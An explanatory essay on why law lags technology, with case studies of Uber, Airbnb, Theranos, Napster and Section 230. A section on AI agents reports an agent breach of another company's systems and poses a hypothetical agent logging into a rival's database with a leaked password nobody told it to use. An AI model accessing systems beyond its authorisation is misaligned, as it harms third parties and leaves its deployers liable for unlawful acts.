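# Why regulation lags technology in Silicon Valley, and whether law can catch up with autonomous AI agents

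## What does it mean to say that law lags behind technology?

The claim that law lags behind technology means that a new product or practice spreads before legislatures, regulators and courts settle which rules apply to it, or before they enforce the rules they already have. People make this claim especially often about Silicon Valley, the cluster of technology companies around the southern end of San Francisco Bay, where firms have often grown large before anyone wrote rules for their business or enforced existing ones against them.

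AI agents make the problem harder. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction of each step. It may break the law without being told to, and it is then not obvious who should be held responsible. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, already lists several recent failures to contain such agents, including a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

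### The pacing problem

Legal scholars usually call law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the standard version in 2011, and later said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He argues that technology is speeding up while the institutions that make law are getting slower. Legislators also tend to write statutes as if circumstances won't change. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it tied the states' duties to the ozone limit then in force, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had to review that limit every five years. The agency changed the limit in 1997, and the duties no longer made sense.

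Administrative lawyers call the slowing of rulemaking "ossification." *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how an American agency that wants to issue a rule must go through cost-benefit analysis, executive oversight and public comment, and then expect a lawsuit. Agency lawyers end up drafting rules with that lawsuit in mind. By the time the agency issues the rule, the product it was meant for may have changed.

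Marchant has stronger evidence about the pace of technology than about the pace of law. The growth curves for transistors and DNA sequencing are well documented. On law, he relies a good deal on anecdotes and on experts in many fields who say the rules are behind, which mostly shows that the complaint is common. Studies also disagree about how much American rulemaking has slowed.

Larry Downes, a business writer with a law degree, has a blunter version called the Law of Disruption. Selby (2010), in *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, traces it to a 1998 book: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially." Downes added legal systems to the list in 2009. Exponential change means repeated multiplication. If computer performance doubles every two years, the rate he takes from Moore's Law, it grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold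 in twenty. A process that moves in equal steps gets only twice as far in twenty years as in ten. If Downes is right, the gap must keep widening. His best illustration, in *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*, is a delivery drone. Amazon waited nearly a year for the Federal Aviation Administration's permission to test one, and by then the approved model was obsolete.

Law, unlike computing power, has no unit of measurement. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) objects that talk of a race treats law and technology as if both were at measurable stages of progress. She argues that a technology matters directly to law when it makes new forms of conduct possible. The electric can opener saved time but required no new law. By the same reasoning, a chip that runs twice as fast need not raise any new legal questions, so a curve of chip performance does not measure how far behind the law is. The drone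 example shows only that one agency was slow to deal with one application.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Speed is only part of the difficulty. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that control of a technology tends to come either too early or too late. Early on, too little is known about the technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

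*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but change is hard because so much else has come to depend on the car.

This is a different problem from Marchant's. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would solve the pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what the statute should say. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a 2026 paper on AI policy, discusses both problems together for generative AI, where many risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use.

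Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said was unavailable. Croy responds by treating foresight as a matter of degree. Someone looking at the electric car in 1990 could forecast far more than someone looking at the petrol car in 1908. That seems right, and it makes the dilemma less absolute than people usually present it, but it doesn't settle whether early regulation is wise in any given case.

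### Four problems under one word

Law often does not lag behind technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that law already governs all conduct, including conduct that involves a new device. Killing someone with a newly invented weapon is still murder. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used to mock a justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

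Where new technology does cause legal trouble, Bennett Moses sorts the trouble into four kinds.

The first is a missing rule. Railways endangered workers and neighbours, and governments had to decide whether railways needed special laws. Governments may also need new rules to promote a technology, as when they subsidised railway construction or required insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation.

The second is an uncertain rule. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two women, so a rule that gave custody to the "mother" no longer had a clear meaning. Similarly, if an error in a medical program harms a patient, the test for liability may depend on whether the program counts as a product or a service. Lawmakers often leave rules vague on purpose, but no drafter could have removed this kind of doubt in advance.

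The third is a rule that covers too much or too little. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park to keep it quiet. The ban would cover a silent car, and it might miss a noisy one that flies overhead.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer intrusion, is a real example of a rule that grew too broad. Congress passed it in 1986 with skilled hackers in mind. Dickinson describes how a 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet, and how computers then spread to every desk and pocket. Because the Act also covers a person who "exceeds authorized access", an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy could arguably have committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court narrowed this reading only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate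 database for private reasons. The Court held by six votes to three that a person does not violate that clause by misusing information they may lawfully access. In this case the law was ahead of the conduct it was meant for, in that it covered far more than Congress had intended.

The fourth kind is an obsolete rule. A California statute of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. This made sense when nobody could test for paternity, but it became arbitrary once blood tests existed, and the legislature did not allow for them until 1980. Bennett Moses also considers a rule obsolete if technology has made it too expensive to enforce, which some critics say is true of copyright on the internet.

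These kinds of lag need different remedies. A court can often settle an uncertain rule by deciding one case, but creating a licensing scheme usually requires a legislature. Some lawyers hope to avoid all these problems by drafting laws that mention no particular technology. In *Governing rapid technological change*, a 2025 study of expert opinion on European AI policy, one respondent called the lag "not universally true" and gave the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act as examples of technology-neutral law.

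Bennett Moses doubts that drafting can keep a law from going out of date. A rule that every car must stop within a set distance treats all known types of brake equally, but it would ban a future car that kept people safe without good brakes. Only something like a duty to preserve human life would never go out of date, and that is too vague for a manufacturer to design a car from.

### Rule lag and enforcement lag

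All four kinds concern the content of the law. A separate delay begins once that content is clear. In an invented example, a company puts delivery robots on a city's pavements in 2020. The city bans motor vehicles from pavements, but nobody knows whether a robot counts as one until the council passes a robot ordinance in 2023. The company ignores the ordinance from the first day, and the city fines it in 2027. The rule lag, the time between a new practice and a rule that clearly covers it, is three years. The enforcement lag, the time between a breach of an existing rule and a sanction or remedy, is four years.

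A faster council would have shortened only the first delay, and more inspectors would have shortened only the second. A single court ruling can also end both delays. If the city had sued in 2020 under the old ban and won, the judgment would have both clarified the rule and punished the breach.

Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) likewise treats writing AI rules and enforcing them as separate difficulties. Privacy law suggests that rules can exist without being effectively enforced. *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2021) reviewed twenty-five studies of the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy act, and none found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Both laws had been enacted, so a missing statute cannot explain the shortfall. Strictly, Lancieri describes a gap rather than a lag, because a lag ends when a breach is sanctioned,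 and a breach that nobody pursues is never sanctioned.

### AI agents and acts that nobody ordered

The amount of independence a system needs to count as an agent is a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agents in use published in 2026, requires that a system can do most of its tasks independently while still relying on its user for critical decisions. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) emphasises tools such as web browsers, which let an agent act in the real world with less human control.

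Every agent has a developer, the company that trains the AI model, and a deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. One company may be both, for example when a laboratory tests its own model.

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to find out what a rival charges. The agent finds a password that one of the rival's staff left in a public file, logs in to the rival's private database and copies the price list. An agent acts without an instruction to do the particular act when a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the unlawful step, as it did here by logging in when nobody had told it to.

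Humans still had a part in the agent's login. The owner chose the task and decided how closely to watch, and the developer trained the model. Requiring the agent to check with its user before critical decisions does not solve the problem, because the agent may not treat the login as critical.

### From the act to a judgment

An investigation would next have to establish what happened, using computer logs, documents and witnesses. Technical attribution would trace the act to the system and account that carried it out, here the shop owner's agent. Legal attribution would assign responsibility for that act to a particular person or company. Technical attribution can succeed without settling legal attribution, because a log that identifies the agent does not determine whether the owner or the developer is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* proposes to link the two through a new kind of legal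 entity, run by AIs and owned by humans, so that an AI's actions can always be traced to a human owner.

A prosecution is a criminal case brought by the state that can end in a fine or prison. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk). The CFAA punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The shop owner intended to learn the prices but did not know there would be a login.

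The rival could also bring a civil suit, usually for money. Negligence is failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was a close enough cause of the harm for the law to count it. Foreseeability can come up at each of these stages. Under one proposal in LawAI's research on injuries by autonomous agents, judges would decide whether a duty exists for broad categories of cases, and examine the specific facts when deciding breach and causation. Because "reasonable care" names no technology, negligence applies to agents without amendment, but nobody knows exactly what care it requires until courts have decided some cases.

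Strict liability holds someone responsible for harm without proof that they intended it or were careless. The claimant must still prove the harm and its cause. Strict liability commonly applies to defective products, so the old question of whether software is a product matters so much to anyone suing over an AI agent.

The standard of proof is how sure the court must be. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most American civil cases, the claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so the same logs might be enough to win a lawsuit but not to convict. Even under the lower standard, the claimant must prove every element of the claim. The CFAA allows civil suits as well as prosecutions, and a rival who sued for unauthorised access under the clause quoted above would still have to show that the access was intentional.

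## Did the law really lag in earlier Silicon Valley cases?

The law lagged less often than people usually think. Existing laws already covered much of what Uber, Airbnb, Theranos and Napster did when they started. In a fifth case, Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, before most of the companies that now rely on it existed. Most of the delay in these cases came from enforcement, and it ranged from about two weeks to more than a decade.

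### Uber in California

UberCab began offering rides in San Francisco in mid-2010. Customers used a phone app to summon and pay for a limousine with a professional driver. By October, the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and similar hired cars, had ordered the company to stop. An online petition, mikerowan's *Let UberCab be Uber*, urged officials to praise innovation instead of stifling it. Techdirt's *Company Making Cab/Limo Rides More Efficient Ordered To Stop* likened the order to earlier ones against a carpooling service in Ontario and a pay-what-you-want taxi service in Tampa. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

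Lyft and SideCar began offering rides in drivers' own cars in San Francisco in 2012, and Uber followed with a cheaper service, UberX. In November 2012 the commission fined each of the three companies $20,000. CPUC (2012) listed only violations of existing state law. The companies had not filed proof of liability insurance, had not enrolled their drivers in drug and alcohol testing, and had no proof of workers' compensation cover for "employee-drivers", a description they disputed for the next decade.

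A month later the commission began work on new rules, and in 2013 its staff signed settlements that let the companies operate in the meantime. But in June 2013 Los Angeles's taxi administrator ordered the same three companies to stop, even though the state had authorised them, as Auto Rental News noted in *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order* (2013).

Uber told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that transport laws didn't apply to it because it was a software company. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected this argument because Uber arranged rides much as a limousine dispatcher does, collected the fare and kept a share. Lyft and SideCar argued instead that passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission rejected that too, citing its 1965 decision about a man who wanted to drive customers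 to his skating arena. In that case, it had held that a business carries people "for compensation" even if the ride is free, so long as the business benefits.

The commissioners called their existing authority over hired cars "clear". They also conceded that the new services did not fit neatly into the usual understanding of taxis or limousines, and created a category for them, the transportation network company. Each company would need a state permit and would have to check its drivers' criminal records, train them and carry insurance. In return, drivers could use their own cars. Hansu Kim, who ran a San Francisco taxi firm, objected that this was an ordinary commercial business and should follow the rules for commercial vehicles, according to Associated Press' *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013). Uber had welcomed the draft in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward*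 (2013).

The length of the lag depends on when you start counting. The new rules came three years after UberCab's launch, but they dealt mainly with private cars, which had been carrying paying passengers for little more than a year. That is quick for a regulator. The commission already had a law, found that the companies were breaking it, fined them, and then rewrote the requirements so that the business could continue. Kim's complaint has some force, because the companies that ignored the old rules got new ones, while his firm had been paying to comply all along.

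Once the rules were in place, the commission enforced them. CPUC (2016) announced a $7.6 million penalty against an Uber subsidiary for failing to report fully and on time, and threatened to suspend the subsidiary's licence if it did not pay within 30 days.

### Greyball

Uber entered Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. City inspectors booked rides to catch its drivers, and Uber responded with a software tool called Greyball. The tool identified accounts that probably belonged to officials and showed those users "ghost" cars that could not pick them up. One inspector booked four rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city traced to government officials, and turned down 29 requests from inspectors between 5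 and 19 December.

Greyball barely delayed Portland. The city ordered Uber to stop and sued it, and Uber agreed to stop operating on 21 December, sixteen days after the inspectors' first failed bookings. The company returned legally in April 2015 under a pilot scheme, and permanent rules took effect in January 2016.

Portland's officials knew in 2014 that Uber drivers were cancelling on them, but they learned about Greyball, the software Uber used to evade them, only when *The New York Times* exposed it in March 2017. The US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation by May, Fortune (2017) reported. Uber maintained that it had built the program to prevent fraud and protect drivers. Portland imposed no fine, according to Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017).

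The city looked for signs that the practice had continued. Since the pilot began, its officers had carried out more than 3,500 field checks on taxis and ride services. For some checks they summoned drivers through the app, which a company could manipulate, and for others they walked up to drivers waiting at the airport. The drivers summoned by app did not do noticeably better, as they should have if Uber had been sending its best drivers to inspectors. The Portland Bureau of Transportation cautioned that this could not prove that nobody had used such a tool.

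### Are Uber's drivers employees?

The question of whether drivers were employees took much longer to settle. Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, sick leave and compensation for injuries at work, but independent contractors generally are not. For years the courts decided who was an employee by weighing a list of factors, which left the status of a driver who chose his own hours open to argument.

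The California Supreme Court's opinion in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024) recounts that the court adopted a stricter test in *Dynamex* (2018). A company that wants to treat a worker as a contractor must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The legislature wrote this test into a statute that took effect in January 2020. That October, an appeal court barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as contractors and said it had "little doubt" the legislature had meant such drivers to be employees.

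Voters reversed this weeks later, passing Proposition 22 in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote. The measure made app-based drivers contractors if they could choose their own hours, refuse rides and work for competitors. It also promised them minimum pay, a health care subsidy and accident insurance. Gig companies spent $224 million on it, according to a CalMatters headline listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*.

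Drivers and a trade union sued in 2021. They argued that the state constitution gives the legislature "unlimited" power over workers' compensation, so voters could not take drivers out of the system by an ordinary ballot measure. A trial judge agreed and struck down all of Proposition 22, but an appeal court reversed him. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the clause on drivers' status, holding that the legislature shares this power with the voters. The court did not decide whether Proposition 22 may restrict the legislature in future. The measure requires a seven-eighths majority in each house for any amendment, and treats a change to the drivers' status as contrary to its purpose.

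There was rule lag here, since the legislature enacted a clear test almost ten years after Uber's launch. The law caught up in 2020, but Uber and Lyft then won a vote to change it. A faster legislature would have given drivers a few more years as employees, at least on paper, but might not have changed their eventual status.

### Airbnb in New York

New York City restricted short-term home rentals about forty years before Airbnb began offering them in 2008. According to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*, since the late 1960s anyone letting a home for less than 30 days has had to live there during the stay and take no more than two guests.

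The state then tightened its own law on apartment buildings. *Helms Realty Corp. et al v. City of New York et al* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, explains that a 2010 amendment, in force from May 2011, reserved ordinary apartments for people who stay at least thirty consecutive days. It was less clear how the law applied to old buildings rented by the room. In 2017 a city appeals board allowed one such building to keep taking short-stay guests, but it abandoned that interpretation two years later. There was no similar doubt about an ordinary apartment rented to tourists while its tenant was away.

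Many people offered short-term rentals anyway. In 2014 the state attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, examined Airbnb's business in the city since 2010, during which time it had grown tenfold. The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbnb listings in New York are mostly illegal, AG says* reports that he found 25,532 of 35,354 private short-term listings, or 72%, appeared to break state or city law. Schneiderman announced a joint enforcement unit. Airbnb called for "sensible rules" that would stop bad actors and protect people who were just sharing their homes.

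Two attempts to regulate the listings followed, and Airbnb weakened both in court. The state banned advertisements for illegal short-term rentals in October 2016. Airbnb sued, and the city settled by promising never to enforce the ban against the company. In 2018 the city passed a law requiring booking sites to hand over data about their hosts. A federal judge suspended the law before it took effect. Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019) said the rule had "threatened to cut" Airbnb's bookings in the city "by half". A second settlement, in 2020, led to a narrower reporting requirement, which took effect in January 2021.

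Inspectors depended largely on complaints from the public. They received about 12,000 between 2017 and 2021 and recorded about 15,700 violations. The city counted 43,000 illegal listings on Airbnb in 2018 alone.

New York City finally changed its method in 2022, when the council passed Local Law 18. Hosts must register with the city, and a booking site must check the registration before it processes a booking. A site that takes a fee for an unregistered let risks a penalty of up to $1,500 or three times the fee. Airbnb sued again, predicting it would lose up to 95% of its net revenue from short lets in the city. The director of the enforcement office replied that an estimated 55% of its revenue came from illegal lets, which Airbnb did little to dispute. Arlene Bluth, a trial judge in the New York County Supreme Court, dismissed the case in *Airbnb, Inc. v New York City Mayor's Off. of Special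 Enforcement* (2023). She found the registration system "inherently rational" and thought chasing complaints was inefficient.

New York City's Local Law 18 took effect in March 2023 (Morris, 2023, *NYC just all but banned Airbnb and Vrbo in a new law*), but the city began enforcing it only that September. Short-term rentals then fell steeply. A single site had more than 38,000 active listings at the start of 2023, compared with 3,000 registrations two years after enforcement began (New York City Office of Special Enforcement, 2025, *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18*). By September 2026 there were 3,522 registered hosts (White Karp, 2026, *Three years after Local Law 18 launch, registered short-term rental hosts number*).

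These figures measure slightly different things. A home can appear in several listings, and for 2018 the city estimated 60,000 illegal listings but at most 18,000 homes. Some registered hosts also break the rules; a property lawyer whom White Karp interviewed cited a city estimate of about a fifth. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate the fall. The effect on rents is much less certain. Business Insider's *NYC's short-term rental ban slashed Airbnb listings* (2024) reported that it was still unclear after a year whether housing had become more affordable, and Airbnb insists that it has not.

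The fifteen years between Airbnb's start and the crackdown were almost entirely a delay in enforcing existing law. The enforcement director describes Local Law 18 as preventing "rentals that were already illegal". Yet the remedy was a new statute, which made booking sites check each rental before taking payment. More inspectors would have helped, but this requirement was much more effective.

### Theranos

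Theranos is the clearest case of an old law that applied from the first day. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in Palo Alto in 2003, promising to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It began testing the public in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, but its own analyser could do only a small number of tests, and the company ran most of the others on machines from established manufacturers. Lying to investors about this was wire fraud under a 1952 federal statute, and nobody has seriously argued that the law was unclear because the technology was new.

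But outsiders had little way of knowing. Tyler Shultz, an employee, complained to New York State's laboratory regulators in 2014 about how Theranos checked the accuracy of its tests. Erika Cheung, a former employee, wrote to federal regulators in September 2015. In October, *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation based largely on what former employees had told its reporter.

Regulators then moved fairly quickly. Federal inspectors had examined the company's California laboratory that autumn, and in January 2016 they warned that its failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. Regulators revoked the laboratory's certificate in July. The fraud cases took longer. In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American investment markets, brought civil charges alleging that Theranos had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, when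 the true figure was little more than $100,000. Prosecutors indicted Holmes that June, and in January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Three of the four guilty verdicts related to money investors had wired in 2014, so enforcement on those counts lagged by about eight years.

Late discovery explains only part of the delay. The press exposed Theranos two years after it began testing the public, and the verdict came more than six years after that. The US Food and Drug Administration could also have looked earlier, but it had long chosen not to apply its medical device rules to tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself. Theranos could therefore sell most of its tests without the agency's review. Because the agency chose not to use a power it had, this was also a matter of enforcement.

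### Napster

Napster faced legal action much sooner. The service launched in June 1999 and let people copy music from one another's computers for free. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index of where to find them. Record companies sued in December, six months after the launch.

The record companies that sued Napster relied on existing copyright law, which can hold a company liable for its users' infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially helped, or if it profited from infringement it had the power to stop. In its defense, Napster cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's video recorder, which protects the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses even if some buyers use it to infringe.

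In July 2000 the trial judge ordered Napster to stop trading the plaintiffs' music, after finding that as many as 87% of the files on the service might be under copyright. An appeal court suspended her order within days but largely sided with the record companies in February 2001. The judges accepted that Napster could not be liable merely for building a system that people could abuse, but they found that it had known about specific infringing files and could have blocked them from its index. Napster went offline in July 2001, about two years after its launch.

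This stopped Napster, but people went on sharing music. Many moved to services such as Grokster, which had no central index for a court to shut down. Film and record companies sued Grokster in October 2001 and lost in two courts, because its design often kept it from knowing what its users were copying. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a firm that promotes its product for infringement is liable for the infringement that results. The case took almost four years from lawsuit to ruling, compared with two years to deal with Napster under the same body of law.

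### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act unusually early. It was the broadest legal protection available to internet companies, but Napster could not use it because Congress had excluded intellectual property.

In 1991 a New York court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In May 1995 another New York court held that Prodigy, a competitor, could be liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud. The judge concluded that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had advertised itself as family-friendly and removed offensive messages. After these rulings, a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

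Within weeks of the Prodigy ruling, two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, drafted Section 230 in response. President Clinton signed it into law in February 1996, less than nine months after the ruling. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. It does not block federal prosecutions. In 1997 an appeal court read it broadly in a case against America Online. Someone had posted advertisements for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them, and he received a stream of threats. Zeran argued that America Online was liable because it had been slow to act after he reported the posts. The court held that Section 230 still protected the company.

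Google was founded in 1998, Facebook in 2004 and YouTube in 2005, all after this rule was in place. People who complain that the law has failed to keep up with social media often mean that Section 230 prevents a lawsuit they think should succeed. They disagree with a choice Congress made, and faster legislation would not have resolved that. If anything, the statute illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because its drafters had message boards in mind and could not have known what recommendation algorithms would do. Congress has substantially narrowed it only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking.

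Section 230's protection has limits. Airbnb argued that it was protected from city laws on short-term rentals because hosts wrote the listings. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2019 in a case about Santa Monica, California, because the city's ordinance regulated the bookings that rental sites processed and did not require the sites to police what hosts wrote. New York's registration law similarly attaches its penalties to transactions.

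### The dates compared

Uber appears three times in this table because its three disputes ran at very different speeds.

| Case | Start | Law then in force | First official action | Outcome | Time from start to outcome | Kind of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's rides in California | 2010; private cars from 2012 | State licensing of hired cars | Order to stop, October 2010 | New rules, September 2013 | 3 years; just over 1 for private cars | Mostly enforcement lag, with some doubt about how the rules fitted |
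| Uber in Portland | December 2014 | City permits | Order to stop and lawsuit, December 2014 | Uber withdrew, December 2014 | 16 days | Almost none; Greyball stayed hidden until 2017 |
| Status of Uber's drivers | 2010 | Older tests of employment | Fine that cited missing workers' compensation cover, November 2012 | Proposition 22, November 2020; upheld July 2024 | 10 years to the vote, 14 to the ruling | Rule lag, then a change in the companies' favour |
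| Airbnb in New York | 2008 | City limits from the late 1960s | State amendment, 2010 | Registration enforced, September 2023 | 15 years | Enforcement lag |
| Theranos | 2003; public testing from 2013 | Fraud and laboratory law | Federal inspections, 2015 | Certificate revoked, July 2016; Holmes convicted, January 2022 | 3 and 8 years from public testing | Enforcement lag |
| Napster | June 1999 | Copyright | Court order, July 2000, after a private suit in December 1999 | Offline, July 2001 | 2 years | Short enforcement lag |
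| Section 230 | 1988 (Prodigy) | Libel law | Ruling against Prodigy, May 1995 | Statute, February 1996 | 8 years; under 1 from the ruling | Short rule lag, with no breach to enforce |

### What went with speed

The novelty of the technology does not explain why the law caught up with some of these businesses sooner than others. Napster was probably the most novel of them, and it was gone in two years. Airbnb was a website for letting rooms, which New York had regulated for decades, yet the law took fifteen years to catch up with it. This fits poorly with the pacing problem as Marchant and Downes describe it, which implies that the law should lag further behind faster-moving technology.

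In the fast cases, an opponent could see the breach and was ready to sue immediately. Anyone could log in to Napster and find the songs, and the record companies had the money and motive to go to court. Portland's officials knew that Uber had no permit, whatever its app showed them. Each case also involved a single company, and stopping it ended the breach on its service. The legal response slowed when Grokster removed the central index.

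In the slow cases, the evidence was scattered or hidden. Airbnb's illegal rentals were spread across tens of thousands of homes, and Theranos kept its results inside its own laboratory. Companies that could afford long legal or political campaigns also gained time, as Airbnb did with its lawsuits and Uber with Proposition 22. Popularity seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since Napster lost despite having tens of millions of users. These cases don't provide enough evidence to explain why enforcement against technology firms is so often slow.

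Five chosen cases also cannot establish how often the law lags in general. They were chosen because they are famous, and companies that officials stop in their first month seldom become famous. Enforcement against the Tampa taxi service that Techdirt mentioned was very quick, and hardly anyone remembers it. A sample of well-known companies will therefore tend to make the law look slower than it is. The sample may also miss undiscovered breaches, which would make the law look faster than it is. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Napster, for example, had rich opponents, a visible breach and a central server, and its history alone cannot show which of these mattered most.

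## What slows enforcement against technology firms?

Enforcement against technology firms is slow mostly for reasons that have little to do with how new the technology is. The company usually holds the evidence, while the agency has fewer people and often shares the case with other agencies. Either side can prolong the case by appealing. Meanwhile, the company keeps earning money from the disputed practice and can lobby for a different rule.

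### Companies hold the evidence

An investigator who wants to know why a company signed a contract, or where it stores its users' data, generally has to ask the company. The company may take months to hand over documents, can fight some requests in court, and may already have destroyed some of the evidence. In the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, Google systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). It continued for several years after receiving notice to preserve evidence, and it trained employees "not to create 'bad' evidence" that regulators might use. The department was arguing its own side, but it was citing the trial judge, Amit Mehta, on this point. He still ruled against Google, though the deletions presumably made the case harder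 to prove.

A company's wrong answer can force a regulator to open a second inquiry. In September 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission began examining transfers of TikTok users' data to China, and TikTok told it that no European data was stored on Chinese servers. In February 2025 TikTok discovered that some was. The commission fined TikTok €530 million that spring over the transfers it had already examined, then opened a second inquiry into the stored data, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Investigators who need an AI company's logs will also depend on the company for accurate information.

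### Staff and money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, has duties under more than 80 statutes, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Congress gave it $383.6 million for 2026. By the FTC's count, it had the equivalent of 1,746 full-time staff in 1979, 894 ten years later, and 1,225 in 2025, still 30% below the 1979 figure. Its budget has grown somewhat faster than consumer prices since 1979, but it now pays for fewer people.

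Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $102.35 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Google's first $100 billion quarter is overshadowed by antitrust loss*. That is about $1.1 billion a day, so the FTC's annual budget equals a little over eight hours of Alphabet's revenue. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that revenue had grown 24% in a year, so the gap is widening.

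The comparison shows that Alphabet can afford whatever defence it thinks worthwhile, while the FTC has to choose which cases to bring. It doesn't show how much Alphabet spends on lawyers, and the FTC needs only enough lawyers to win the cases it brings. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits and the need to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals justified a larger budget. He is asking for $426.7 million for 2027, but even that would pay for only 1,183 staff, fewer than the agency had in 2025.

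Winning cases does not ease the shortage, because agencies generally don't keep the fines. The $1 billion penalty that Amazon agreed to pay in an FTC case in 2025 goes to the US Treasury, and the Irish regulator's fines go to the state. The Irish regulator's 2025 budget was €29.12 million, about an eighteenth of the fine it imposed on TikTok.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission grew from 213 staff in early 2024 (Euronews, 2025) to 295 by the end of 2025. But new cases rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, and it closed 11,734. Most of these cases are small, but staff still have to read them. Many people now use AI to write their complaints, which the commission says has added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork.

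Technical skill is also scarce. Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but users' privacy must be protected first. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires the government plaintiffs to decide on the safeguards after consulting a new Technical Committee. Google then has up to six months to build them.

### Ireland and the rest of Europe

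The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is meant to spare companies from dealing with a separate privacy regulator in every country. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead. For Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, that country is Ireland.

The lead regulator cannot decide alone. It investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If the regulators can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, takes a binding vote.

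The case over Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States went through every stage of cross-border enforcement under the GDPR. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, first complained about the transfers in 2013. After years of litigation, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own inquiry in August 2020, and in July 2022 it sent other European regulators a draft decision that included no fine. Regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board sided with them in April 2023. A month later the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine in the GDPR's history. The consultation took about ten months, and most of the decade since Schrems's complaint had passed before it began.

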